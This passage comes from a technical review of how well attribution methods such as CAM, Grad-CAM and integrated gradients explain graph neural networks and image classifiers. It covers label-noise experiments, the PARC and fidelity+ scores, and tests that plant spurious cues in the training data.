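The attribution methods were CAM, two versions of Grad-CAM, integrated gradients (IG), gradient times input, and SmoothGrad, which here averages gradient times input over 100 noisy copies of the molecule. For GATs, the comparison also included the network's attention weights. Since the known answers mark only atoms, each bond's score was split equally between its two atoms.

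A random-attribution control gave every atom and bond a random score. This control is useful because random scores do not always average an AUROC of 0.5 in this benchmark. If a molecule has two benzene rings, the benchmark accepts the first, the second or both as correct, and scores the map against whichever option fits best. In a molecule of 20 atoms with two separate rings, this raises the average AUROC for random scores to about 0.6.

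### How well the maps matched the known answer

Before adding label noise, Sanchez-Lengeling and colleagues measured attribution accuracy on networks that performed well. They tried 195 configurations for each combination of network design, attribution method and task, and kept the best tenth. CAM and IG had the highest attribution accuracy, and their lead was statistically significant in 90% of the pairwise comparisons. Their accuracy also varied least across configurations, although only 37.5% of those comparisons were significant. GCNs gave the most accurate maps on average, while the accuracy of Graph Nets' maps varied widely with every method.

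Untrained networks with random weights produced maps that were no better than random on average. This is reassuring because it means the methods do not find benzene rings without a trained network. On images, by contrast, some methods trace an object's outline even when the network has learned nothing.

Later benchmarks with other tasks and networks ranked the methods differently. Rao, Zheng and Yang (2021), in *Quantitative Evaluation of Explainable Graph Neural Networks for Molecular Property Prediction*, considered the 2020 tasks too simple because a real property such as toxicity can have dozens of causes. They added a task with 46 known warning structures for mutagenicity and another with 12 for liver damage. Gradient times input and IG did best on these tasks, ahead of CAM, and Graph Nets was among the network designs with the best maps.

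Sanchez-Lengeling and colleagues explain their results by suggesting that methods "directly related to predicted labels" do better, and they name CAM and IG as examples. Rao and colleagues use the same phrase to explain theirs, but apply it to gradient times input and IG. This explanation doesn't tell us much because it can be applied to whichever methods score best.

The liver task also shows why attribution accuracy should be read together with performance. The task was to sort 587 compounds into three classes, and the networks got between 38% and 43% right. Always guessing the largest class would be right for about 39% of the whole dataset. Yet attribution accuracy, on a different measure from AUROC, was between 0.835 and 0.938. Rao and colleagues take this as a sign that the networks had detected implicit relationships. But if networks with almost no skill produce such accurate maps,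 the accuracy may come from something other than what the networks learned about liver damage.

*B-XAIC Dataset* (Proszewska, Danel and Rymarczyk, 2025), a much larger benchmark, ranked IG in the middle of the methods it tested, which did not include CAM or Grad-CAM. It used 50,000 molecules and seven tasks, from spotting a boron atom to counting rings. The best network, a graph isomorphism network (GIN), solved the tasks almost perfectly.

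| Method | AUROC when the pattern is present | Share of maps without outliers when it is absent |
|---|---|---|
| Guided backpropagation | 0.84 | 0.41 |
| Gradient | 0.82 | 0.52 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.72 | 0.39 |
| Gradient times input | 0.71 | 0.54 |

The last column covers cases where AUROC cannot be calculated. If a molecule contains no boron, for example, the map should not highlight any atoms, so Proszewska and colleagues checked whether it did. IG maps singled out atoms in about 60% of such cases. A chemist who sees a bright fragment in an IG map therefore cannot conclude that the network has found the pattern.

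Guided backpropagation came first in this benchmark, although it had failed the label permutation test on images. A method's high accuracy on a well-trained network does not show that it would reveal a bad one. The label-noise experiment was meant to test whether it would.

### What happened when the labels got worse

Sanchez-Lengeling and colleagues shuffled the labels in a growing share of the training set, from 0% to 100%, and trained a network at each step. They computed PARC for each attribution method from the networks' performance on test molecules and the accuracy of its maps. They repeated the experiment eight times.

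Shuffling the same share of labels flips more of them in some tasks than in others, because the flip rate depends on the class balance. A full shuffle flips 50% of the labels in a balanced benzene task. In a task that requires two groups, only a quarter of the molecules are positive, and a full shuffle flips 2 · ¼ · ¾ = 37.5% of the labels. With three groups, one molecule in eight is positive, and the flip rate is 22%. This does not directly affect PARC, which compares the maps with the network's performance, not with the amount of noise.

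CAM had the highest PARC overall. Excluding Graph Nets, its advantage was significant (p < 0.05) in 94% of the comparisons. It ranked first in every task for GCNs, MPNNs and GATs. In the paper's example, GCNs trained on the benzene task, the accuracy of CAM maps rose and fell with the network's performance, while the accuracy of gradient times input did not track it closely.

The choice of network mattered too, though the evidence for this is weaker. PARC was highest for MPNNs and GCNs, but only 23.3% of the comparisons between networks were significant. With Graph Nets, the relation between performance and attribution accuracy varied widely, and the best method depended on the task.

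The 94% is the share of comparisons in which the difference was statistically significant, so it does not measure how large CAM's lead was. It also covers only three of the four designs, because Sanchez-Lengeling and colleagues excluded Graph Nets for their high variability. That is reasonable for a statistical test, but the variability is the main finding for someone who uses a Graph Net.

### Integrated gradients and Grad-CAM as a pair

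CAM stood out in the label-noise experiment. The paper singles out neither IG nor Grad-CAM in its discussion of label noise, and the experiment did not find that these two methods track model quality. IG and CAM both had a high PARC in a separate experiment, in which the training data contained a planted cue.

The pairing may come from the paper's recommendations. Sanchez-Lengeling and colleagues advise using CAM with a GCN. Where CAM is impossible because the network does not end in a global pooling step, they suggest IG or, failing that, Grad-CAM. For graphs without node information, they recommend Grad-CAM first. But this advice is based on everything they measured, including attribution accuracy and the stability of maps when a molecule changes slightly, so a method can rank second or third without tracking model performance especially well.

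On graphs, CAM's result carries over at best to the last-layer variant of Grad-CAM, even though CAM is almost a special case of Grad-CAM on images. The other variant also uses the early layers, which contain information about an atom's immediate surroundings that the network may never use for its prediction.

No other study seems to report that IG and Grad-CAM both track performance under label noise. The closest, *Assessing the validity of saliency maps for abnormality localization in medical imaging* (2020), supports the claim only for Grad-CAM. The study randomly flipped the labels of medical images, retrained the network and measured how well the maps still overlapped with boxes drawn around the abnormalities. Grad-CAM maps got much worse, but maps from the plain gradient and a SmoothGrad version of IG did not degrade significantly.

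This does not directly contradict the results on molecules, where IG works under different conditions. With a black baseline, IG always gives black pixels a score of zero, but no atom gets an automatic zero because every real atom differs from the null graph. IG could therefore do well on molecules and badly on X-rays, so a good result on one is weak evidence about the other.

### PARC by hand

Suppose an experimenter trains five networks on increasingly noisy labels and scores the maps of two attribution methods:

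| Network | Task AUROC | Attribution AUROC, method A | Attribution AUROC, method B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.98 | 0.56 | 0.90 |
| 2 | 0.94 | 0.55 | 0.92 |
| 3 | 0.85 | 0.54 | 0.91 |
| 4 | 0.70 | 0.53 | 0.89 |
| 5 | 0.52 | 0.52 | 0.60 |

Five networks make ten pairs. For method A, the better network has the more accurate maps in all ten, so

PARC = (10 − 0)/10 = 1.0

For method B, two pairs go the wrong way. Network 1 performs better than networks 2 and 3 but has slightly less accurate maps (0.90 against 0.92 and 0.91). The other eight pairs agree, so

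PARC = (8 − 2)/10 = 0.6

By this measure, method A is perfectly faithful and method B is mediocre. Yet method A's maps are close to random even for the best network, while method B finds the right atoms in four of the five networks. The damage also affects method B's accuracy more, lowering it by 0.30 from the first network to the last, compared with 0.04 for method A. Method B scores lower only because of differences of 0.01 and 0.02 among three good networks, which could easily be due to chance.

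Sanchez-Lengeling and colleagues report attribution accuracy separately, and CAM did well on both measures, so their recommendation of CAM does not have this problem.

PARC is also unreliable for a short series. Five networks can be ranked in 120 orders, and 14 of these give a PARC of 0.6 or more. The random-attribution control would therefore reach method B's score about 12% of the time. Repeating the experiment, as the 2020 study did, reduces this risk.

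A later adaptation of the measure has the same weakness and a new one. In *PAGE*, Shin, Kim and Shin (2022) evaluated a method that explains a whole class by finding a typical pattern, or prototype, such as a benzene ring. They trained eleven networks, corrupting from 0% to 50% of the training labels in steps of 5%, and computed Kendall's tau as before. They replaced attribution accuracy with the probability that the network assigned to the class when given the prototype as input.

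The correlations for PAGE ranged from 0.22 to 0.82 over six datasets. On the benzene dataset, 34 of the 55 pairs agreed, giving a tau of 0.24. For eleven unrelated values, tau has a standard deviation of 0.23, so this result is hard to tell from chance. On two datasets of molecules, labelled by solubility and by mutagenicity, Shin and colleagues saw no clear relation, because the networks tended to perform badly as soon as some labels were wrong.

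Changing the measure also makes the test easier to pass without using the network. A method that always returned a benzene ring would fail under the original PARC but would probably do well under the adapted version, because networks trained on noisier labels tend to be less confident that a ring belongs to the class.

### Should a worse network have worse maps?

PARC assumes that a faithful method's maps become less accurate as the network gets worse. But the ground-truth attribution comes from the task, so it stays the same when noisy labels change the network. If a network trained on noisy labels still uses the benzene ring to make its predictions, a faithful map should still show the ring.

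If 25% of the labels in a balanced benzene task are wrong, an ideal learner should predict a probability of 0.75 for molecules with a ring and 0.25 for the rest, instead of 1 and 0. The ring now makes half as much difference to the prediction, so the scores in the map shrink, but the ring atoms still rank first and attribution AUROC stays at 1. Task AUROC also stays at 1, because every molecule with a ring still ranks above every molecule without one. With unlimited data, neither AUROC would fall until all the labels were shuffled.

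Real networks get worse much earlier, because they train on a limited number of examples and fit accidental patterns in the wrong labels. The effect on the map then depends on whether these patterns replace the ring or add to it.

A small example shows that performance can fall while a faithful map stays perfectly accurate. Let a network compute its score by adding 1 for each atom in a benzene ring, subtracting 0.5 for each oxygen and adding 0.5 for each nitrogen. The terms for oxygen and nitrogen are accidents of the noisy labels. A molecule with one ring and eight oxygens scores

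6 · 1 − 8 · 0.5 = 2

and a molecule with no ring and five nitrogens scores

5 · 0.5 = 2.5

The network wrongly ranks the second molecule higher. An exact map gives each atom the term it adds to the sum, so the six ring atoms get 1 and all other atoms get 0.5 or less. The map's attribution AUROC is 1, the same as for a network without the accidental terms. In a series of networks where those terms grew from 0 to 0.9, performance would fall but attribution accuracy would not change. PARC would show no relation between the two and would rate an exact method as unfaithful.

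Networks can also reach perfect performance without using all the features that a task's designers intended. In *AttributionLab*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) trained an image network on a task whose relevant features were objects in the centre and at the edge. It reached 100% training accuracy while ignoring the objects in the centre. A map that marked only the edge would be faithful to this network but score badly against the designed answer. Zhang and colleagues therefore set the weights of their test networks by hand to know exactly which pixels each network used. This solves the problem for a fixed network, but it can't be used to test the effects of label noise, which only affects networks that learn from the labels.

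Fontanesi, Micheli and Podda (2024), in *XAI and Bias of Deep Graph Networks*, found the same problem in GNNs using methods that included CAM and IG. They trained three GNN designs on artificial graphs whose class depended on an attached shape, such as a grid or a five-node "house". All three classified every graph correctly, but the maps matched the shapes poorly for one of them, a graph echo state network (GESN), whose message-passing weights are random and never trained.

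The explanation was a second rule that nobody had intended. In three of the four datasets, graphs of one class had a higher average number of links per node, and a simple threshold on that average separated the classes perfectly. Fontanesi and colleagues then marked the nodes with more than three links as an alternative ground truth and scored the same maps again:

| Dataset | Network | CAM, shape as answer | CAM, links as answer | IG, shape as answer | IG, links as answer |
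|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid or no shape | GESN | 0.81 | 1.00 | 0.81 | 1.00 |
| Grid or no shape | GIN | 0.95 | 0.82 | 0.86 | 1.00 |
| House or cycle | GESN | 0.77 | 1.00 | 0.78 | 1.00 |
| House or cycle | GIN | 0.91 | 0.81 | 1.00 | 0.41 |
| Grid and house, or only one | GESN | 0.70 | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.99 |
| Grid and house, or only one | GIN | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.83 | 1.00 |

CAM seems to do badly on GESN when scored against the shape, but it gets a perfect score against the links. An experimenter who scored CAM only against the shape would fault it even though it had described the network correctly.

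This evaluation is partly circular, because Fontanesi and colleagues used the maps to work out which rule a network had learned and then judged the maps by that rule. For GIN, the two methods point to different rules on two of the datasets, with CAM fitting the shape better and IG fitting the links better. Fontanesi and colleagues suspect that IG tends to favour well-connected nodes when the nodes carry no information of their own, as in these datasets. If so, a perfect IG score for the second rule is partly a result of that tendency. The agreement between CAM and IG on GESN is better evidence, because the two methods compute their scores differently.

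In the label-noise experiment, noise might cause a network to switch from one rule to another. Balanced datasets make this less likely but do not rule it out. If the network did switch, attribution accuracy could rise or fall even though the method described the network equally well before and after.

To justify PARC, Sanchez-Lengeling and colleagues argue that people use attribution maps both to understand working models and to debug broken ones, and that a map equally accurate for both is of little help with either. They compare PARC to the plots researchers use to check whether a model's confidence matches how often it is right. Each point in PARC is a whole network trained at one noise level, rather than a group of predictions as in those plots. The analogy is limited because confidence has a definite target (predictions made with 80% confidence should be right 80% of the time), while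 PARC only compares rankings.

A better argument for the experiment is that all the methods explained the same networks. On the benzene task, CAM's accuracy followed the networks' performance, but the accuracy of gradient times input did not. The networks cannot account for this difference, so at least one method must have misrepresented them.

The way CAM works suggests that gradient times input missed a real change. In these GNNs, the last step before the prediction is a sum over atoms, and CAM gives each atom its own term in that sum. If CAM maps got worse as the labels did, the damaged networks were drawing more of their score from the wrong atoms. The accidental patterns must have become strong enough to outrank the ring, which they did not do in the example with oxygen and nitrogen.

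One weakness in this reasoning is that every atom has absorbed information from its neighbours by the last layer, so the term for an atom next to the ring may still reflect the ring. A direct check would be to replace the ring in test molecules with a similar structure and measure how much each damaged network's output changes. This would show how much the network still depends on the ring without using any attribution method, and PARC could then compare the maps with this dependence instead of with performance.

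### Objections from the reviewers

NeurIPS published its four reviews of the paper by Sanchez-Lengeling and colleagues, so readers can see what changed before publication. The reviewers liked the idea and the open-source benchmark but criticized the data, the choice of methods and settings, and the measures.

Two reviewers objected that the datasets were limited to molecules and doubted that the conclusions would hold elsewhere. One gave the example of social networks, which differ from molecules in scale. The published paper added the three tasks with artificial graphs. These probably add little support for the result on label noise, because they involve predictions about single nodes, whereas CAM, which ranked first in every task outside Graph Nets, needs a network that pools all nodes into one prediction. Sanchez-Lengeling and colleagues acknowledge that their selection of tasks is not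 exhaustive.

Another reviewer noted that the paper left out graph attention networks (GATs) and GNNExplainer, a well-known method that learns which part of a graph a prediction depends on. The final version includes GATs and their attention weights, which turned out to be poor explanations. It takes its artificial tasks from the GNNExplainer paper but does not test GNNExplainer.

The fourth reviewer pointed out that the study varied the networks' settings but kept those of the attribution methods fixed, although attribution methods can be sensitive to their settings. The main text of the published paper still compares only one setting per method. For SmoothGrad, the team chose the amount of noise and the number of copies that gave the best attribution AUROC on the benzene task. This may have given SmoothGrad an advantage on that task, and the same settings may not have been the best for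 the others. The same reviewer asked for statistical tests, which the published version includes and which produced the 94% figure for CAM.

That reviewer also found PARC very similar to an earlier faithfulness measure by Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola, but the similarity is mostly that both use a correlation. The earlier measure removes parts of the input to a single model and checks whether the output falls most for the parts with the highest scores. PARC compares a series of models without removing any input. The reviewer also suggested borrowing removal tests from image research, but these are harder to apply to molecules. A photograph with a grey patch is still recognisably the same photograph, whereas removing an atom creates a different molecule, which may be unlike anything the network has seen.

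The replies did not fully satisfy the reviewers. One lowered their rating from 7 to 6 because major concerns remained, and the fourth reviewer still wanted to know why the chosen measures were necessary or sufficient. The meta-reviewer of Sanchez-Lengeling and colleagues' paper also mentioned concerns about the datasets and evaluation measures, and asked for revisions if the conference accepted the paper.

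## Small amounts of label error: explanation scores and accuracy come apart

PARC gives higher scores to attribution methods whose maps get worse along with the network. But a few wrong labels may not make a network noticeably worse, and it is then less obvious what should happen to its explanations. Two studies of such networks seem to contradict each other. Zhong and colleagues found that a common score for explanations fell sharply while accuracy barely changed. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020), in *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, found that attribution maps hardly changed, even for the mislabeled images.

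### Fidelity+ falls while accuracy holds

Zhong and colleagues tested two methods made for graphs. GNNExplainer searches each graph separately for a small set of links that is enough to preserve the network's prediction. PGExplainer trains a second network on many graphs, and that network can then mark the important links in a new graph. The study did not include IG, CAM or Grad-CAM, so it is relevant to those methods only for what it shows about the score.

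The networks were GCNs and GINs, trained on four datasets. MUTAG contains 4,337 molecules, and Graph-Twitter contains 6,940 short texts turned into graphs and sorted into three sentiment classes. BA-2motifs and BA-Multi-Shapes each contain 1,000 artificial graphs whose class depends on the shapes attached to them. All results are averages of three runs.

Replacing 25% of the training labels in MUTAG lowered a GCN's accuracy from 81.8% to 76.8%. GNNExplainer's fidelity+, the fall in the predicted class's probability when the parts it marks as important are removed, dropped from 0.375 to 0.142. On Graph-Twitter, the GCN's accuracy was 63.5% both with clean labels and with 20% of them wrong, but GNNExplainer's fidelity+ fell from 0.605 to 0.186.

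Fidelity+ then recovered as label noise increased further. On MUTAG, it fell to its lowest point, 0.104, with half the labels replaced, and rose back to 0.405 with all of them replaced. Accuracy with all labels replaced was only 18.9%, because the network had learned the classes with their labels swapped. Zhong and colleagues show that, for one molecule, PGExplainer missed the relevant nitro groups at 50% noise and found them again at 100%.

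Zhong and colleagues conclude that even minor label noise substantially harms the quality of explanations. They suspect this happens mainly because the networks' predicted probabilities fall, and the explainers use those probabilities as input. But the probabilities also enter the formula for fidelity+ directly, so the score would fall even if the explainer marked the same links. They did not calculate how large this effect should be, though the calculation is short.

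### How much of the fall is lost confidence

Let P be the true probability that a graph belongs to a class, and let e be the flip rate in a task with two classes. A training label names this class either because the class is correct and the label was left alone, or because the other class is correct and the label was flipped:

(1 − e) · P + e · (1 − P) = e + (1 − 2e) · P

*Learning with Symmetric Label Noise* (2015) gives the same formula. A network that learns these probabilities perfectly is less confident than one trained on clean labels. If P is 0.98 and a quarter of the labels are wrong, it predicts 0.25 + 0.5 · 0.98 = 0.74.

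Accuracy does not fall, because 0.74 is still above one half. *Deep Learning is Provably Robust to Symmetric Label Noise* (2022) points out that with two classes and random flips, the best decision rule stays the same until half the labels are wrong. The lower confidence doesn't mean that the predictions are less reliable either, since the network in the example is right 98% of the time when its confidence is 74%. *Robustness and Reliability When Training With Noisy Labels* (2021) proves that probabilities learned from such noisy labels are less certain on average and do not match the true ones.

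Now suppose that removing the marked part of a graph lowers the clean probability from P to Q. After training on noisy labels, the fall is

[e + (1 − 2e) · P] − [e + (1 − 2e) · Q] = (1 − 2e) · (P − Q)

Fidelity+ therefore shrinks by the factor 1 − 2e, although the map has not changed. When e exceeds 50%, the network predicts the opposite class and the factor becomes 2e − 1, so the score rises again. If the clean network's predicted probability is P = 1 and removing the shape lowers it to Q = 0.5, fidelity+ should be 0.5, 0.25, 0, 0.25 and 0.5 at the five noise levels.

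The results for GNNExplainer on the artificial graphs come close:

| Labels replaced | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calculated | 0.500 | 0.250 | 0 | 0.250 | 0.500 |
| BA-2motifs, GCN | 0.496 | 0.207 | 0.129 | 0.235 | 0.554 |
| BA-2motifs, GIN | 0.486 | 0.205 | −0.002 | 0.209 | 0.477 |
| BA-Multi-Shapes, GCN | 0.479 | 0.230 | 0.031 | 0.204 | 0.522 |
| BA-Multi-Shapes, GIN | 0.488 | 0.206 | 0.002 | 0.217 | 0.480 |

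The models' lower confidence therefore probably explains much of the reported damage to explanations. At 25% noise, fidelity+ fell by 52% to 58% in these four cases. Dividing the noisy scores by 1 − 2e to remove the expected effect of confidence reduces the fall to between 4% and 17%. For the GCN on MUTAG, the same correction reduces it from 62% to 24%.

The remainder may reflect worse maps, or the networks may have lost more confidence than the formula predicts. The calculation assumes that a network learns the noisy probabilities exactly, both for intact graphs and for graphs with parts missing. Real networks also memorise some of the wrong labels and pick up accidental patterns.

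### Where the calculation does not fit

The real datasets follow the formula less closely. For the GCN on MUTAG, scaling the clean score of 0.375 gives 0.188, 0, 0.188 and 0.375 at the four noise levels, but the reported scores were 0.142, 0.104, 0.290 and 0.405. The clearest mismatch is the 0.104 at 50%, where the labels carry no information and should leave nothing to explain. The network had probably learned accidental patterns. Fidelity+ always measures the drop in probability of the class that the network predicts, so disturbing such a pattern will tend to lower that probability and produce a positive score.

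The formula is different for Graph-Twitter because it has three classes. A wrong label could be either of the other two, so the factor is 1 − 1.5e, and the labels only become uninformative when two thirds are wrong. At 100% error, each label only rules out one class, which is much less information than the original label gave, so fidelity+ should recover only partly. GNNExplainer with a GCN fits this pattern, with scores of 0.605, 0.161, 0.055, 0.012 and 0.121. The other three combinations of explainer and network had their lowest scores at 50% and returned to about their original level or above at 100%, which the formula does not explain.

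PGExplainer with a GIN gives the best evidence of a real failure. On BA-2motifs, its fidelity+ was 0.316 with clean labels and only 11% lower with 10% of the labels wrong. With 15% wrong, it was 99% lower, although the network still classified 98.5% of the test graphs correctly. Fidelity+ did not recover when all the labels were inverted, even though the network could then tell the shapes apart almost perfectly. Lower network confidence cannot explain this. The sudden drop suggests that the training of PGExplainer's own second network failed, a risk that methods without a training step do not have.

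### A high score without a good map

The scores for clean labels have a further problem. Zhong and colleagues also report fidelity−, the fall in probability when only the marked parts are kept. A good map should have a low fidelity−, since the marked shape should be enough for the prediction. But for GNNExplainer on the artificial graphs, keeping only the marked links lowered the probability by the same amount as deleting them, to three decimal places, with both networks. On BA-2motifs with a GCN, for example, both scores were 0.496.

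One possible explanation is that the map marked only part of the shape, so neither piece contained all of it. Another is that the network does not work properly on any cut-up graph. *Towards Robust Fidelity for Evaluating Explainability of Graph Neural Networks* (2023) raises this objection to fidelity scores in general, arguing that graphs with missing links may be unlike anything in the training data, so the network's output for them may mean little.

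If the network put every damaged graph into the same class, the average score would still be about 0.5, because the probability would fall by 1 for half of the graphs and stay the same for the rest. Fidelity+ would then measure little besides the network's initial confidence, which would also explain why the calculated values fit so well. A random-attribution control might have scored just as highly, but the study did not include one.

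Zhong and colleagues reject fidelity− as a measure for this kind of experiment because it approaches zero, its best value, when labels become ambiguous. The same argument counts against fidelity+, which approaches zero for the same reason. But zero is the worst value for fidelity+, so the distortion looks like a real decline in explanation quality.

A variant of the score would avoid part of this problem. *Quantifying Explanation Quality in Graph Neural Networks using Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2026) defines fidelity+ as the share of graphs whose predicted class changes when the marked parts are removed. Under the formula for two classes, predicted classes don't change until the flip rate reaches 50%, so this score would not fall merely because the network became less confident. It would still depend on how the network handles graphs with parts removed.

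### Maps of mislabelled images

Adebayo and colleagues tested whether attribution maps can help a developer find wrong labels. They trained a convolutional network on 8,600 photographs to tell birds from dogs, with 10% of the training labels flipped. Its accuracy on test images was 88%, compared with 94% for a normally trained network. For mislabelled training images, they then compared this network's maps with those from a network trained on the same images with correct labels.

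The maps looked alike for every method tested, including the gradient, SmoothGrad, IG and guided backpropagation, with SSIM ranging from 0.73 to 0.99. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that these methods might be ineffective for identifying mislabelled examples.

This does not necessarily contradict the fall in fidelity+. If wrong labels only make a network less confident, its output changes from f to e + (1 − 2e) · f, and the slope for every pixel becomes

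(1 − 2e) · ∂f/∂xᵢ

With 10% of the labels flipped, every score in a gradient map shrinks to 0.8 times its original value. The study rescaled each map to run from 0 to 1 before computing the SSIM, which removes this factor. The network's map would therefore be unchanged by SSIM, but its fidelity+ would be 20% lower. A reader couldn't tell from either number whether the network had started to use different evidence.

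It is also unclear how much the maps should have changed. If the network still classifies a mislabelled bird as a bird, an unchanged map is correct. The training accuracy was 93.2%. If this was measured against the labels as given, the network must have reproduced at least 32% of the wrong ones, since the correctly labelled images could contribute at most 90 percentage points. Adebayo and colleagues do not report separate results for the wrong labels that the network memorised and those it did not.

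Even for a memorised label, their measure could miss a change. Their gradient map uses the absolute values of the slopes, so a beak that counts as evidence for "bird" in one network and against it in the other gets the same score. SSIM can also be high for networks that have little in common. In another experiment, they explained pictures of clothing using a network trained on clothing and one trained on digits. The gradient maps had an SSIM of 0.70, but the rank correlation between their scores was 0.001. For the mislabelled images, they report only the SSIM.

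A developer who sees a normal-looking map still has no reason to check the label. Methods that examine the training data directly seem more promising for finding label errors. In a small trial, Adebayo and colleagues ranked training images by how strongly each one influenced the network's prediction for that same image. This influence tends to be high when the network had to memorise the label. A developer following the ranking would have had to check 11% of the training set on average to find a given mislabelled image, compared with about 50% when checking in random order. They caution that this needs much more testing.

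### What people do with the maps

The same paper includes a study with 54 participants, most of whom had some experience with machine learning. They acted as quality testers at a company that sells animal classifiers. For each model, they saw pictures of dogs with the predicted breeds and attribution maps, and rated whether the model was ready to sell, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely").

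The defective model in this part was much worse than the one with 10% wrong labels because, according to the appendix, its training labels were completely random. Participants rejected it, with median ratings of 1 for the gradient, 2 for SmoothGrad and 1 for IG, compared with 4, 4 and 3 for a normal model. But most of them said they rejected it because of its wrong predictions, not the maps. People who know dogs can tell a beagle from a Saint Bernard without a map, and Adebayo and colleagues note that people might rely more on maps in a field they know less about. We therefore can't tell from this study whether people would notice a model trained on data with a few wrong labels, which would make few obvious mistakes.

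The maps did have some influence, as participants distinguished the normal model from the one trained on random labels less sharply when they saw IG maps. The normal model's average rating was 3.88 with gradient maps and 3.77 with SmoothGrad maps, but only 2.81 with IG maps. The model trained on random labels was rated higher with IG maps, at 1.94 on average, than with SmoothGrad maps, at 1.31. (An average of 1.31 is impossible with the reported median of 2, so the paper probably swaps two of the medians.)

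In a later experiment, Im, Andreas and Zhou (2023, *Evaluating the Utility of Model Explanations for Model Development*) asked people with machine-learning experience to compare two networks meant to detect buses and trains. One was trained on mislabelled data in which all the positive examples showed cars, vans or trucks. Participants studied 32 examples and then judged which network was more likely to be right on each of 12 images.

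Participants without maps chose correctly 67.8% of the time. With Grad-CAM maps, they chose correctly 68.6% of the time when the maps accompanied only the examples, and 66.7% when the maps also accompanied the test images. The corresponding figures for SmoothGrad were 80.0% and 48.9%. None of these results differed statistically significantly from the result without maps after correction for multiple comparisons. Even with artificial maps designed to reveal the answer, participants chose correctly at most 75.6% of the time. The study was small, with a margin of error of about ten percentage points for each group, so it cannot rule out a moderate benefit. It does show that people can fail to spot a badly mislabelled training set even with maps designed to expose it.

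### Studies from 2025 and 2026

More recent work suggests the type of wrong label matters. In *An Analysis of Concept Bottleneck Models*, Park, Mun and colleagues (2025) studied networks that first predict readable features, such as the colour of a bird's back, and then name the species from those features alone. The features serve as the explanation, in place of an attribution map. On a dataset of 200 bird species, flipping 20% of the feature labels and changing 20% of the species labels lowered accuracy from 74.3% to 50.4%. A score for how well the network's internal representations matched the features fell from 84.3% to 71.8%.

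Here accuracy fell faster than the explanation score, the reverse of what happened on graphs. Wrong feature labels alone caused almost all of the loss in accuracy. This is plausible because the network bases its decision on 112 features, and small errors in many of them add up.

*Benchmarking explainable AI methods for toxicophore detection and toxicity prediction* (Khasanova and Tetko, 2026) comes closest to testing IG and Grad-CAM under small amounts of label noise. The researchers trained networks to predict from a molecule's written formula whether it causes mutations, and flipped between 0% and 50% of the training labels in seven steps. At each step, they measured the cosine distance between the maps of five methods, which is 0 when two maps have the same pattern. They rescaled all maps first, so a drop in the networks' confidence alone should have had little effect on this measure.

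IG agreed closely with GradientSHAP and DeepLIFT at every noise level, but Grad-CAM and occlusion, which masks one symbol of the formula at a time, diverged further from the other methods as noise increased. Khasanova and Tetko describe an "explainability cliff" at an AUROC of about 0.65, below which agreement between methods drops sharply. The change was more gradual in a second task, predicting which substances reach the brain.

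They attribute the disagreement mainly to the networks' poor performance, but some of their results suggest that the methods are responsible. Grad-CAM disagreed most with the others on an easier task, recognising chemical groups, which the network did perfectly. Its distance from IG on that task was 0.33 for molecules that contained the group, compared with 0.18 for mutagenicity with clean labels.

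Agreement between methods is also a poor substitute for attribution accuracy. IG, GradientSHAP and DeepLIFT are closely related calculations, and they still agreed when half the labels were wrong and there was nothing left to learn. Matching maps from all three therefore don't show that the network is any good. Khasanova and Tetko did not score the maps against known toxic groups at each noise level, but they show maps of one molecule before and after AUROC fell from 0.85 to 0.66. After the fall, all five methods still highlighted the toxic part, an epoxide ring, but the scores were weaker and spread to a neighbouring carbon atom.

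Real labelling errors are often systematic, for instance when a laboratory test consistently misses one type of substance. Khasanova and Tetko imitated this by changing only the labels linked to a particular toxic group. The maps became unstable mainly for that group and stayed comparatively stable for other chemical patterns. If the group is rare, the network's overall accuracy may hardly change, so a developer who checks only accuracy would not know which maps to distrust.

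## Experiments that plant a false cue in the training data

Label noise makes a network worse, but the experimenter still has to guess what the network learned instead. Other experiments plant an easily learned cue in the training data, such as a watermark that appears on images of only one class. The experimenter confirms that the trained network relies on the cue, then checks whether the attribution map highlights it.

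### A second chemical group in the molecules

Sanchez-Lengeling and colleagues planted a false cue, the chemical group Q, in their training molecules. The label always depended on a different group, P. In each training set, half of the molecules had neither group and the other half all had P. The share of molecules with P that also had Q increased from one training set to the next. When the two groups nearly always occur together, a network can get the training labels right by detecting either group or both.

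Two test sets separated these possibilities. Both included molecules with neither group. The first also had molecules with P but not Q, and the second also had molecules with both. In the paper's example, which used GCNs and CAM, performance on the first test set fell as Q became more common in training. The networks had come to depend on Q, even though the label never depended on it. Performance on the second test set rose from random to highly accurate, and the CAM maps marked the atoms of P and Q with increasing accuracy.

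The team ran the experiment ten times for each combination of network, method and task. They computed PARC from how well the network performed on molecules with both groups and how accurately the maps marked both groups. CAM and IG had consistently high PARC across pairs of groups and network designs (p < 0.05 in 48.8% of the comparisons, excluding Graph Nets). With Graph Nets, the best method again depended on the task.

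This is the most direct evidence that IG tracks what a network relies on, but it doesn't extend to Grad-CAM.

The first networks in the series performed near randomly on molecules that had both groups. They trained on few or no molecules with Q, so if they had simply learned to find P, they should still have recognised it in those molecules. They must have learned something else, and the main text also does not explain what. Part of the rise in attribution accuracy may therefore reflect networks getting better at the task in general, as in the label-noise experiment.

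The scoring also assumes that the final networks used both groups. Take a molecule with 20 atoms, six of them in P and four in Q. If a network uses only Q, an exact map gives every other atom a score of zero. Its attribution AUROC for "P and Q" is then

(4 · 1 + 6 · 0.5)/10 = 0.7

because the atoms of P tie with the ten irrelevant atoms. The test sets show that the networks needed Q, but not whether they still used P.

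### Accuracy above a known ceiling

Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2022) found a way to prove that a network uses a planted cue. In *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, they made the labels partly random so that the original features could no longer predict them well, then added a cue that matched the new labels.

Suppose a network must tell apart two similar seabirds, the common tern and Forster's tern. Each photograph keeps its label with probability r = 0.7 and otherwise gets the other label. Nothing in the photograph reveals which labels changed, so even a perfect bird expert would match only 70% of the labels. In general, the highest expected accuracy from the birds alone is the larger of r and 1 − r. If we then watermark every photograph now labeled "common tern", a network that uses the watermark can reach 100%, and one that scores 95% must be using it.

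On a finite test set, a network could beat the ceiling by luck. Zhou and colleagues used 200 test images per pair of species, so 95% means at least 190 correct answers. The binomial distribution gives the chance that a network at the ceiling does this well without the cue:

| Labels kept (r) | Ceiling | Chance of at least 95% by luck |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50% | less than 1 in 10⁴³ |
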